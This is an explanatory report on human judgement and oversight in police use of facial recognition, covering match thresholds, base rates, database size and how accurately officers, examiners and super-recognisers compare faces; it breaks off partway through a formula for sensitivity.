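# Human judgement and oversight in police use of automated facial recognition

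## How police use facial recognition and where officers make decisions

Facial recognition software estimates how similar two faces are. Police use it to identify an unknown person, or to find a wanted person in a crowd, by comparing a new picture with photographs of people they have already identified. Researchers built the first such systems in the 1960s. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has run searches since 2011. British forces have used the technology for around a decade, according to the criminal justice writer Russell Webster.

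Almost every force that uses facial recognition assures the public that an officer makes the decision. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing in England and Wales, states in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that the technology "is not automated decision making", because officers and trained operators always choose whether and how to use a suggested match. The value of this assurance depends on whether the person checking can see an error, has the time and skill to catch it, and is willing to overrule a machine that is often right. It also depends on whether someone is accountable for the result when the check fails.

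### From a face to a score

POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, divides facial recognition into three steps. In the first, the software finds a face in the picture. In the second, it converts the face into a template, a list of numbers. Modern products do this with a neural network that engineers have trained on large numbers of photographs until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. No single number in the list stands for a nose or an eyebrow, so an officer cannot tell from a template which feature produced the match.

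In the third step the software compares the new template with each stored one and computes a similarity score, a number for how alike the two faces are. One common method treats the templates *a* and *b* as arrows in a space of many dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The closer the arrows are to pointing in the same direction, the closer *s* is to 1. Suppliers use their own formulas and scales, so scores from different products can't be compared directly.

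The score measures how similar the faces in two pictures are, not the probability that they belong to the same person, so a score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance. That probability also depends on how many other faces the software compared and whether the right person was among them. If police search a set of photographs that does not include the culprit, the software can still find the closest lookalike, perhaps with a high score, but the chance that this is the right person is zero.

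Police set a match threshold, the score above which the software reports a possible match. Some live systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to POST. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong matches but more missed ones.

A false positive is a reported match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to report a match when both images show the same person. London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, and POST counts 2,067 of them as true, which leaves ten false positives. The published error rate of 0.0003% is a share of all the faces that passed the cameras. An officer deciding whether to act on an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which is about one in 200. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports that the National Physical Laboratory put the chance of recognising a person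 on the list at 89%, so roughly one in nine people on the list would pass the cameras without an alert.

Officers on the street see only the system's alerts, so a careful officer can reject a false positive but cannot notice a false negative. People can also add errors by accepting a wrong match or rejecting a correct one.

### Three uses

Police run a retrospective search after an event. Investigators obtain footage from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a doorbell or social media, and send a still of the unknown person, called the probe image, to someone trained in the software. The software compares the probe image with a reference database of photographs of known people. In Britain, these are usually the custody photographs on the Police National Database, which police forces share.

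The search returns a candidate list, a ranked set of the most similar faces. A reviewer, meaning anyone who compares the images behind a suggested match, then goes through the list. Only one person can be the person in the probe image, so reviewing a long list mostly means rejecting candidates. If police have never photographed the suspect, every candidate is wrong. When the correct face was in the database, the software returned it in 99% of searches, according to the Home Office guide's report of tests by the National Physical Laboratory.

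Live facial recognition scans people as they pass a camera, which police mount on a van or a lamppost. The system compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find, such as suspects, people wanted by the courts or missing people. When a match scores above the threshold, officers nearby receive an alert showing the camera still and the watchlist photograph. As the person walks away, the officers compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't trigger an alert. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes a pilot in the London borough of Croydon in which police fixed cameras to street furniture and monitored them remotely, with officers on the ground. This arrangement allows one person to watch the screen and another to make the stop.

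In a phone scan, which UK police call operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone in front of them and an app searches for the person's name. Its main purpose is to identify people who cannot or will not say who they are, including people who are drunk, injured or giving a false name, without taking them to a police station. The officer has an advantage over every other reviewer because they can compare the stored photograph with the person up close.

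| | Retrospective search | Live recognition | Phone scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New picture | Still from footage of an event | Every face that passes the camera | Photograph of the person the officer has met |
| Compared with | Reference database, mostly custody photographs | Watchlist for that operation | Custody photographs and other police databases |
| What the officer receives | Candidate list, after an operator has reviewed it | Alert with two pictures | Possible identity, on the phone |
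| Who compares the faces | Trained operator, then investigating officer | Officer near the camera | Officer who took the photograph |
| Question to settle | Who is this, and did they do it? | Is this the person we are looking for? | Who is this? |

The distinctions between these uses are already becoming less clear. *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* reports that West Midlands Police told Liberty Investigates it had begun using images from officers' body-worn cameras to run searches "in real time". These searches are similar in speed to a phone scan, but the images come from a moving camera and the officer need not ask anyone to stand still.

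### The decisions in order

People make at least seven decisions between the first picture and the end of a case. The NYPD sets out its own sequence in unusual detail in its impact and use policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026). The policy covers only retrospective searches because the department does not use live recognition.

1. Someone chooses the image and the photographs to search. In New York the detective on the case submits one or more pictures with a case number, and a separate facial recognition investigator selects the probe image and can send unsuitable ones back. In live use the matching choices are whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the camera.

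2. The force sets the match threshold. It does so before the operation, so the officer who later receives an alert works with a balance of errors that somebody else has struck.

3. A reviewer compares the faces. The NYPD's investigators go through eyes, ears, nose, mouth, chin, hairline, scars and tattoos, then pass any possible match to colleagues for peer review and to a supervisor for final approval. British practice for a retrospective search is a trained operator followed by the investigating officer. A live alert may get one officer and a few seconds.

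4. An officer decides whether to act on the match: to stop the person, to open a line of enquiry, or to let it go.

5. Investigators look for corroboration, which is evidence independent of the facial match that links the person to the event. The NYPD leaves this to the detective who asked for the search, and so to someone who already wants a name.

6. An officer decides whether to arrest. In England and Wales the officer must have reasonable grounds for thinking that this person is responsible for an offence, and must be able to justify the arrest. American law requires probable cause.

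7. Someone records what happened. In New York a "possible match report" goes into the case file with the probe image and a warning that the match alone does not justify an arrest.

The first two decisions determine what every later reviewer can see, and the officers who make the later decisions may know little about how the first two were made. Speed also matters. In a retrospective search, the decisions can be spread over days and several people. On the street, one or two officers may go from comparing the faces to making an arrest within minutes, with only the person's own answers as new information.

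Police may also skip steps that their policy sets out. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that about a third of the facial recognition searches run by the NYPD's Intelligence Division in 2025 went ahead without a supervisor's review. CaraComp sells face-comparison software, and its article draws on the local news site Patch. Some of the missing reviews may be harmless, since current policy requires a supervisor's approval only for searches that yield a possible match. But The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* recounts that the city's Department of Investigation also found gaps in the NYPD's training, oversight and record keeping in a November 2026 report.

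### Leads and evidence

British and American police state the same rule in different words. The Home Office's factsheet describes a retrospective match as "only ever one piece of intelligence". The NYPD treats a possible match as an investigative lead, which by itself cannot justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant.

A lead is a reason to look at someone, while evidence helps to prove that the person did what the police suspect. An anonymous call naming someone as a burglar is a lead, and that person's fingerprints on the inside of the window are evidence. The call may well be right, but the police are supposed to check before they arrest anyone.

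A facial match should be treated as a lead, like a phoned-in tip, for two reasons. First, the software picked this person out of millions because they look like the person in the picture. A detective who compares the two photographs and finds them alike is partly repeating that selection, so the comparison is much weaker support than it feels. Second, even a correct match only places a person in a picture. The man on the shop's camera may be the thief, or he may be a customer who was standing next to the thief.

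Establishing grounds to act is usually less of a problem in live recognition than in retrospective searches. If someone is on the watchlist because a court has issued a warrant, the police already have grounds, and officers only need to confirm the person's identity after an alert. They can often do this by asking for a name and checking it. In a retrospective search, officers must establish both identity and grounds, and a match is evidence only of identity.

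His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported in November 2026 that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". It also found that in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action. Both findings appear in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's coverage.

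Knowing the rule against arresting someone on a facial recognition match alone may not be enough either. The NYPD states that it has never done so, but its officers arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after using facial recognition in a public lewdness case. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and, by his account, the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody, The Chief reports, and the case against him was later dropped. The arrest is consistent with the NYPD's statement because any further step, however weak, satisfies the rule.

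### Scale

Retrospective searching is routine in Britain. Police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to HMICFRS figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). A possible match can be a stranger, so the 74% is not an accuracy rate. The total is about 24,300 searches a month, slightly below the Home Office factsheet's figure of "over 25,000". POST reports 252,798 searches for the calendar year 2024, so use has grown by about 15%, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same forces. The Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records.

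The nearest comparable figure for the United States is from New York, where the NYPD ran about 26,000 facial recognition searches in 2025, according to CaraComp. British police run roughly that many in a month.

Live recognition is less widespread but expanding quickly. Cameras scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales in 2024, and by March 2026 POST counted 13 of the 43 forces there as users. Police in Scotland and Northern Ireland had only retrospective search. Cambridgeshire, which was not among the 13, has since scanned 56,000 faces in its first operations, in Peterborough (Elworthy, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*, 2026). The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The Croydon pilot led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and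 March 2026, about one for every 2,700 of the more than 470,000 people who passed the cameras.

Phone scans are still rare. South Wales Police, one of the few forces to use them, scanned 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, according to force figures in Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). More than half of the scans were of people whom officers suspected of a crime, or who were unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. Gwent Police also uses the phone app, and the Metropolitan Police is trying it out.

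Most public debate is about live cameras, but they give human reviewers much less work than retrospective searches do. The Metropolitan Police, the country's largest user of live cameras, had about 2,000 alerts to review in a year. Retrospective searches number close to 300,000, and when one returns a list of candidates, someone has to decide whether any of them is the right person.

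## Choosing the image, the database and the match threshold

Before a reviewer opens a candidate list, other people have chosen the image to search with, the database to search, and the match threshold, which is how similar two faces must be for the software to report them. A bad choice can put a stranger at the top of the list or leave the right person off it.

### The probe image

Footage of one person can contain hundreds of frames, and someone has to pick one to search with. The ideal probe image for the Police National Database shows the person facing the camera, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025). If the frame contains several faces, the operator has to check which one the software has picked up. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which reports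 tests of that database's software, describes searches in which a small face in the background caused a false recognition. An operator can mark the eyes by hand and search again, and the testers did this for 28 pictures that had given odd results.

Picture quality affects missed matches and false positives differently. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) degraded computer-generated faces in one respect at a time and searched for them in a database of 167 faces. Missed matches rose as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives were rarer overall and peaked when the picture was close to its original quality. Cuellar and her colleagues find this worrying because investigators are least likely to question a match from a clear picture.

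*Peepers & Pixels* (2025) warns that heavy blur and very low resolution produce more false positives. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) found that sunglasses reduced accuracy about as much as noticeable blur did. With both sunglasses and blur, one algorithm ranked the wrong person first in 4.5% of searches for white women.

The findings probably disagree because the researchers counted errors differently. A poor picture tends to lower everyone's similarity score, including the right person's. Cuellar and colleagues used a fixed threshold, so a poor picture often produced no match. In the sunglasses experiment, whoever came first counted, however low the score, and a stranger can easily come first once the right person's score has dropped. A blurred still can therefore result in either a missed suspect or a false lead, depending on how the police have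 set up the search.

When an image is poor, the best decision is sometimes not to search. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he did not commit after a facial recognition search using a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* says nobody could expect a reliable identification from such a picture.

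Police have also searched with pictures of somebody else. In 2017, NYPD detectives got no useful result from a pixelated still of a man suspected of stealing beer. One of them thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson and picked a suspect from the results. In a 2018 presentation, the department's facial recognition detectives described pasting another man's lips over a suspect's open mouth and replacing closed eyes with open ones found online. Several American forces allowed searches with artists' sketches. Researchers at Michigan State University tested this in 2013 on a database of 10,000 photographs, and the right person was among the top 200 candidates in fewer than 7% of searches.

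Software cannot distinguish the parts of a face that a camera recorded from the parts that a detective added. After an edit, the similarity score measures how closely a candidate resembles the edited picture. A reviewer who uses the same picture will see the same false resemblance, and can only discover that it is false by checking the original, which does not exist when the search image is a sketch.

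Current NYPD policy limits edits to brightness correction, cropping and rotation. It defines the probe image as a picture of the unknown person, which rules out using a photo of a celebrity lookalike instead. The policy still leaves investigators to judge whether a picture is good enough to search with. Police Scotland had no policy of its own on facial searches when the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reviewed them. Inspectors in England and Wales have since found forces searching with poor images.

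### Fixed lists and thresholds

Testers measure a search system with two rates. The true positive identification rate covers searches for people who are in the database, and the false positive identification rate covers searches for people who are not:

true positive identification rate = searches that return the right person ÷ searches for people who are in the database

false positive identification rate = searches that return anyone above the threshold ÷ searches for people who are not in the database

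The share of people the system misses is 100% minus the true positive identification rate. Testers can calculate both rates because they know who is in their database. An investigator with a still from a shop camera doesn't know whether the person in it has ever been in custody, so police cannot work out these rates from their search records alone.

The simplest kind of search has no threshold and returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this "investigation" in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), and calls a search with a threshold "identification". A fixed list is very likely to include the right person if they are in the database. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But the list is just as long when the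 person is not in the database, so the reviewer can't tell from its length that they are missing.

With a threshold, the software can return an empty list, but it misses more matches. At a threshold of 0.90, the laboratory recorded no false positives in 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, and the software found 91.9% of the people who were. At 0.70, it found 99.8% of the people in the database, but returned at least one wrong person in 32.6% of searches for people who were not in it.

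No technical rule determines where on this scale a force should set its threshold. Patrick Grother of NIST says the system's owner sets the threshold "to implement a policy". He also shows how much the scales of different products can differ, using two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A recent product from Paravision gave them 0.41, a strong match, while a 2014 product from NEC gave them 0.56, a failed match.

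A system's default match threshold can easily become police policy. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's Rekognition at its default threshold of 80%, and the software matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that it was dangerous to sell a system with an inaccurate default and so little guidance, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

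A carefully chosen threshold can still fail when image quality drops. The faces in the National Physical Laboratory's tests had about 200 pixels between the eyes. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) degraded mugshots of Black men until there were only about five pixels between the eyes. They set a threshold using good pictures. In searches for people in the database, the top candidate cleared it 99.8% of the time with good pictures, 33% with moderately degraded ones and 0.9% with the worst. Tuning the threshold to the worst pictures raised the last figure to 64%, but a stranger then cleared the threshold in 35% of searches for people who were not in the database. A police force could not tune the threshold this way in practice, because it would need to know in advance which people were in the database.

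Pangelinan and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no threshold. They run ten separately trained versions of the software and accept a match only if all ten rank the same person first. With the worst pictures, the method accepted 28% to 46% of people who were in the database, depending on the database, and named the right person at least 97% of the time. It wrongly accepted fewer than 3% of people who were not in the database. The ten versions were near copies of one another, and the researchers have not tried the method on real surveillance footage.

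### The database and the watchlist

Adding people to a database makes the closest lookalike closer. If the most similar stranger among 1,000 people scores 0.6, adding another million people cannot lower that score, and one of them will probably beat it. The effect on false positives is easy to estimate. If each stranger has a chance *f* of scoring above the threshold, the chance that at least one of *N* strangers does so is

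1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If *f*, the false match rate per comparison, is one in a million, a search of a 1,000-person watchlist will produce a false match about 0.1% of the time, while a search of 16 million photographs will produce about 16 false matches on average. This calculation treats every comparison as independent and equally likely to produce a false match, which isn't quite true, since relatives look alike and false positive rates differ between demographic groups.

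In its test, the National Physical Laboratory searched about 180,000 photographs and measured a false positive identification rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85. Police can search around 90 times as many photographs in the Police National Database, where the formula above would give a rate of roughly 16% at the same threshold. This is only a rough estimate, but it shows that operators can get false positives far more often than a good test result would suggest.

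Pangelinan and colleagues measured the effect of database size in small-scale experiments. With the worst pictures, all ten versions of their software agreed on one person in 46% of searches for people in a database of 2,500, and in 33% when the database held 12,500. For moderately degraded pictures, increasing the number of photographs per person from one to four raised agreement from 78% to 89%. Picture quality mattered far more than database size in these experiments, but the researchers caution that their largest database had about 51,000 images. Clearview AI, which sells searches to police, reports having more than 70 billion.

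A larger database is also more likely to include the culprit, so police have to decide whose faces belong in it rather than choose the smallest one. The NYPD searches only arrest and parole photographs, excluding those from arrests that a court has sealed. To search any others, investigators must state a reason and have three senior officials approve the search for that specific case.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports that the British database contains many duplicates, and hundreds of thousands of photographs of innocent people from England and Wales that police are keeping unlawfully, despite a 2012 High Court ruling. A search in a burglary case can return any of these people as a candidate, but it can't find a burglar whom police have never photographed. The Commissioner also found that a software fault had made many Scottish custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 too small and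 compressed to search, so a search can also miss people whom police have photographed.

A watchlist for live recognition is much shorter, which reduces chance matches, but it needs good photographs too. Poor pictures of two different people can look alike because both lack detail. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used low-quality pictures in its list of suspected shoplifters, and the Federation of American Scientists links these pictures to the large number of false matches that led staff to confront innocent customers.

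### How often the person is there

The probability that a match is correct depends on the two error rates and on the base rate, which here means how often the person in the probe image is in the database.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches with a true positive identification rate of 95% and a false positive identification rate of 5%, and the person they are looking for is in the database in 400 of them. The software finds that person in 380 of the 400 searches. It also returns a stranger in 5% of the other 600, which makes 30 wrong leads. Of the 410 leads, 380 (93%) are right.

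Now suppose the person is in the database in only 50 of the 1,000 searches. The software finds 47.5 of them on average and returns a stranger in 5% of the other 950, which is also 47.5. Half of the leads are wrong, although the software, the threshold and the two error rates are all the same as before. In general, if *p* is the share of searches in which the person is in the database, *t* is the true positive identification rate and *f* is now the false positive identification rate for a whole search,

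share of leads that are right = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Police do not know *p*, and it will vary with the kind of crime. A force searching for repeat shoplifters will probably find more of them in its custody photographs than a force searching for people at a protest. Scottish data suggests that *p* could be low, as the Commissioner found evidence of 57 positive matches from 3,813 searches of the national database in 2023–24, or 1.5%. That is not a direct measure of *p*, because Police Scotland kept little data on results and could not search some of its own photographs. It is also far below the 74% of British searches that returned a possible match, probably mostly because the Scottish figure counts only matches that people accepted.

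Base rates are usually much lower in live recognition, since most passers-by are not on any list. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. If the system recognises 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, officers will receive nine correct alerts and about ten false ones. More than half of the alerts will be wrong, despite the low rate of false alerts per person scanned.

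In 2024–25, the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate was less than a thirtieth of the one in the example. At that rate, the example would produce nine correct alerts and an average of 0.3 false ones, so 97% would be correct. Officers can expect most alerts from a live system to be correct only if its false alert rate is extremely low.

These examples are simplified. They use the same error rates for every picture, although error rates differ greatly between sharp and blurred images. They count one lead per search, but a real search can return several strangers, sometimes alongside the right person. The live example assumes that each person passes the camera once. None of the calculations includes human review of the faces.

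### Workload and missed cases

The table applies the National Physical Laboratory's measured rates to the first example, in which 400 of the 1,000 people are in the database and 600 are not.

| Threshold | True positive identification rate | False positive identification rate | People missed, of 400 | Searches returning only strangers, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 32 | 0 |
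| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 10 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2 | 79 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 1 | 196 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 22 more people and adds only about one false lead. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds about ten more people but gives reviewers 194 more searches in which every candidate is the wrong person, or about 20 for each extra person found. If only 50 of the 1,000 people were in the database, there would be about 250 of these searches for each extra person found. Without any threshold, a list of 50 candidates per search would give reviewers 50,000 pictures, at least 49,600 of them of the wrong person if each person in the database had one photograph there. The rates come from good pictures and a fairly small database, so the trade-offs are likely to be worse in real searches.

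A force with few reviewers has a reason to raise the threshold, and a detective with an unsolved case has a reason to lower it. British police chiefs raised the national database's threshold and then reversed the change. The people who choose the threshold can see false leads more easily than missed matches. Reviewers see every false lead and have to spend time on it, but a missed match only shows up as a search with no result, the same as a search for someone the police have never photographed.

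## How accurately people compare unfamiliar faces

Most people recognise their friends easily, even in bad pictures, but are much worse at comparing two photographs of a stranger. *More than a sum of parts* describes an experiment in which people matched photographs to poor CCTV images. Participants who knew the people in the pictures were right about 90% of the time, and participants who didn't know them did significantly worse with the same pictures.

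Strangers' faces are hard to match because two photographs of one person can look quite different and photographs of two people can look alike. *Unfamiliar face matching ability predicts the slope of face learning* explains that a face becomes familiar when someone sees it vary, for example with lighting, hairstyle, expression and health. A reviewer with one custody photograph has seen none of this variation, so they can't tell whether a difference between two pictures comes from the person or from the camera.

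In *The Role of Within-Person Variability in Forming Stable Face Representations*, Andrews and Burton (2013) asked people to sort photographs of two strangers into one pile per person. Participants who didn't know how many strangers were pictured made 7.5 piles on average. *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* describes an earlier version of this experiment that used photographs of Dutch celebrities. British participants sorted each celebrity's photographs into several piles, but Dutch participants, who knew the faces, sorted them perfectly.

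People also make mistakes when comparing a photo with someone in front of them. *Learning Faces* cites a field study in which supermarket staff failed more than half the time to notice that a customer's photo ID showed somebody else, even though they knew they were being studied. An officer who stops someone after a live alert makes much the same comparison.

### Choosing from a candidate list

Candidate lists are harder still, because the software has picked the strangers for their resemblance to the person in the probe image. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists from the software that Australian passport officers used to catch applicants who already had a passport in another name. Each list showed the eight faces most similar to the applicant's from over a million passport photographs. In half of the lists,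 the researchers replaced one stranger's photograph with an older one of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there.

In the first experiment, 36 students judged 45% of the lists for adult applicants correctly, 41% for adolescents and young adults, and 39% for children. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%.

The second experiment included passport officers who used the software at work and checked about 60 lists a day. With 18 seconds per list, 24 of these officers scored 48.1%, and 48 students and members of the public scored 47.6%. The officers had worked there for eight years on average, but those with longer service were no more accurate. Seven specialist facial examiners scored 69.1%. They missed the applicant as often as everyone else, but they were much less likely to pick the wrong person, the error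 that can lead police to an innocent person.

The software in this test is now outdated. In a benchmark from that period, it put the right person among the top eight matches about 90% of the time, and White and colleagues estimated that human error would roughly halve such figures in practice. The findings about people are still relevant because better software has not made strangers' faces easier to compare. The test may have overestimated participants' accuracy, since the applicant was present in half of the lists. Real passport fraud is rare, and other experiments suggest that people are worse at spotting things that seldom occur.

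Longer candidate lists make reviewers less accurate. Heyer and colleagues gave Australian government face examiners lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026). With longer lists, the examiners chose the wrong person more often and the right person less often. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Michigan police wrongly arrested, the examiner chose the ninth candidate on a list of 243.

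### How facial examiners work

A facial examiner breaks the face into parts and compares them one at a time (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026, *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*). The examiner compares the shape, symmetry, position and relative size of each feature, such as the nose or an ear, in the two pictures, and also looks for scars and tattoos. Training can take several years, and a single comparison can take days.

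The examiner then reports a conclusion on a scale, which typically runs from strong support for "different people", through a neutral midpoint, to strong support for "same person". In many laboratories, colleagues also review the comparison.

The fullest test of examiners is *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018). The researchers chose 20 pairs of photographs that had proved very difficult for both people and older software. Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale, and the researchers measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

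| Group | Number of people | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Staff trained to make faster, less rigorous comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The students took the test in one sitting, while everyone else had three months and could use image software, so part of the gap between students and examiners may come from time and effort. The fingerprint examiners are a fairer comparison because they had the same three months and are used to careful visual work. All three groups of face specialists scored higher than they did, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant.

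Job title is a weak predictor of an individual's accuracy. Each specialist group included at least one person who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included at least one person who made no errors. However, examiners were rarely both wrong and certain. They gave the strongest "same person" rating to only 0.9% of the pairs that showed different people.

Phillips and colleagues also tested four algorithms. The oldest, from 2015, matched the median student, and the best, from 2017, scored 0.96, slightly above the median examiner. These results are also history. Abbasi of the University of Notre Dame now describes the top software as equal to the best human experts, in the Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*

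Combining examiners' judgements can greatly improve accuracy. When Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of four examiners who had worked separately, the median score rose to a perfect 1. A police force can't assume that its own peer review brings the same gain, because a colleague who already knows the first examiner's answer may simply repeat it.

### How strong a conclusion is

An examiner's conclusion is meant to convey a likelihood ratio:

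likelihood ratio = probability of these observations if the pictures show the same person ÷ probability of these observations if they show two different people

A ratio of 1 means the comparison favours neither answer. Multiplying the odds based on the other evidence by the ratio gives the odds after the comparison. If the odds are 1 to 100 that the suspect is the person in the picture, a ratio of 27 raises them to 27 to 100, or a probability of about 21%.

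Aggadi and colleagues used the spread of examiners' answers to estimate how strong the evidence from each pair was. For one same-person pair in the 2018 test, 30 of the 57 examiners reported strong support for "same person", which one published scale equates with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. The estimated ratio for that pair was about 27. The highest estimate in any of the tests that Aggadi and colleagues analysed was about 500.

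These estimates pool many examiners' answers, and some of the tests used pictures chosen to be difficult, so a pair of clear photographs in a real case could justify a stronger conclusion. Even so, the estimates suggest that a detective or juror who hears "strong support" is likely to overestimate the strength of the evidence.

### Super-recognisers

Super-recognisers are people who are naturally exceptional at recognising or matching faces. The Metropolitan Police was the first force to explore using tests to select them. Definitions vary, and Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021) complain in *When two fields collide* that researchers select super-recognisers inconsistently.

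*Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for super-recognisers in the New South Wales Police Force. About 1,600 staff completed three standard face tests. Their average was about the same as the general public's on two of the tests and higher on the third. Only 15 people, about 1%, met the strict criterion of scoring at least 1.7 standard deviations above the public's average on all three.

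Eleven of the 15 super-recognisers took further laboratory tests, including the passport candidate lists. They were right on 73% of the lists, about the same as the facial examiners. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* gives a similar result for seven other super-recognisers, who scored 76% against 69% for examiners, a difference that could be due to chance. When Dunn and colleagues showed pairs of faces for two seconds, super-recognisers beat examiners, but with 30 seconds the two groups did equally well. Their speed would make super-recognisers useful in live recognition, where officers have little time.

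Choosing the right people is difficult. Dunn and colleagues also tried a weaker criterion, a high average across the three tests. Of the 38 people in the laboratory who met it, including the 11 above, 12 failed to reach the same standard again in either memory or matching. No super-recogniser or examiner was perfect on the most realistic matching tests.

Super-recognisers also tend to be surer of their answers than forensic examiners are. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole rating scale, while super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends. Dunn and colleagues note that super-recognisers tend to make more high-confidence errors than examiners do, so an investigator has less warning that a super-recogniser's confident answer could be wrong.

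### Short training courses

Many agencies don't require people who use facial recognition to have any training in comparing faces, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Those that do often rely on short courses. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) tested four such courses by measuring accuracy before and after.

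Two one-hour online courses and a half-day in-person course made no difference to accuracy. The half-day course had 204 trainees from an Australian government agency, and 93% of them believed they had improved. The course could do harm if this false confidence makes reviewers less willing to ask for a second opinion.

The fourth course lasted three days and taught staff of a UK police service to compare faces feature by feature. The 32 trainees improved on a standard test with good photographs, reaching 93%, but did not improve on a test made from the kind of pictures they see at work, such as a mugshot beside a CCTV still. They scored 72% on that test after the course, compared with 71% for students who had taken courses known to be ineffective. Towler and colleagues suggest that poor pictures may not contain enough detail for the method to help.

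Some brief training does improve accuracy. In *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, people learned from 14 slides to compare ears and facial marks such as moles and freckles, and became more accurate with masked faces. The training focused on features that are useful for telling faces apart, rather than on facial anatomy in general. It can help only when the camera has captured those features.

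It is unclear why examiners do so much better than people who have taken short courses. They may have more natural talent, or they may learn from years of mentoring and feedback. Ordinary reviewers seldom get mentoring or feedback, which may be why the passport officers' years of service had not made them more accurate.

### How well people catch the software's mistakes

Most face-matching tests use pairs of faces chosen by researchers, whereas police reviewers see pairs chosen by software. The dangerous pairs are the software's false positives. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports how often untrained people catch these errors.

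The researchers ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people. They then sorted the highest-scoring pairs of different people into three bands by the strictest threshold each pair could pass. A pair in the least strict band would pass a threshold at which the software wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of different people, but not a threshold of one in 10,000. A pair in the strictest band would pass at one in 100,000 but not at one in a million.

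Each of the 801 volunteers judged 12 pairs from one algorithm: three from each band and three that actually showed the same person. They answered on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same, with no time limit. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

| | Laxest band | Middle band | Strictest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's false match rate | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
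| False positives that people accepted | 8.5% | About 10% | 21% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.81 | 1.70 | 1.24 |

The middle percentage follows from the study's other figures. Sensitivity measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart, whatever their general leaning towards "same" or "different":

*d′* = *z*(share of true pairs accepted) − *z*(share of false pairs accepted)
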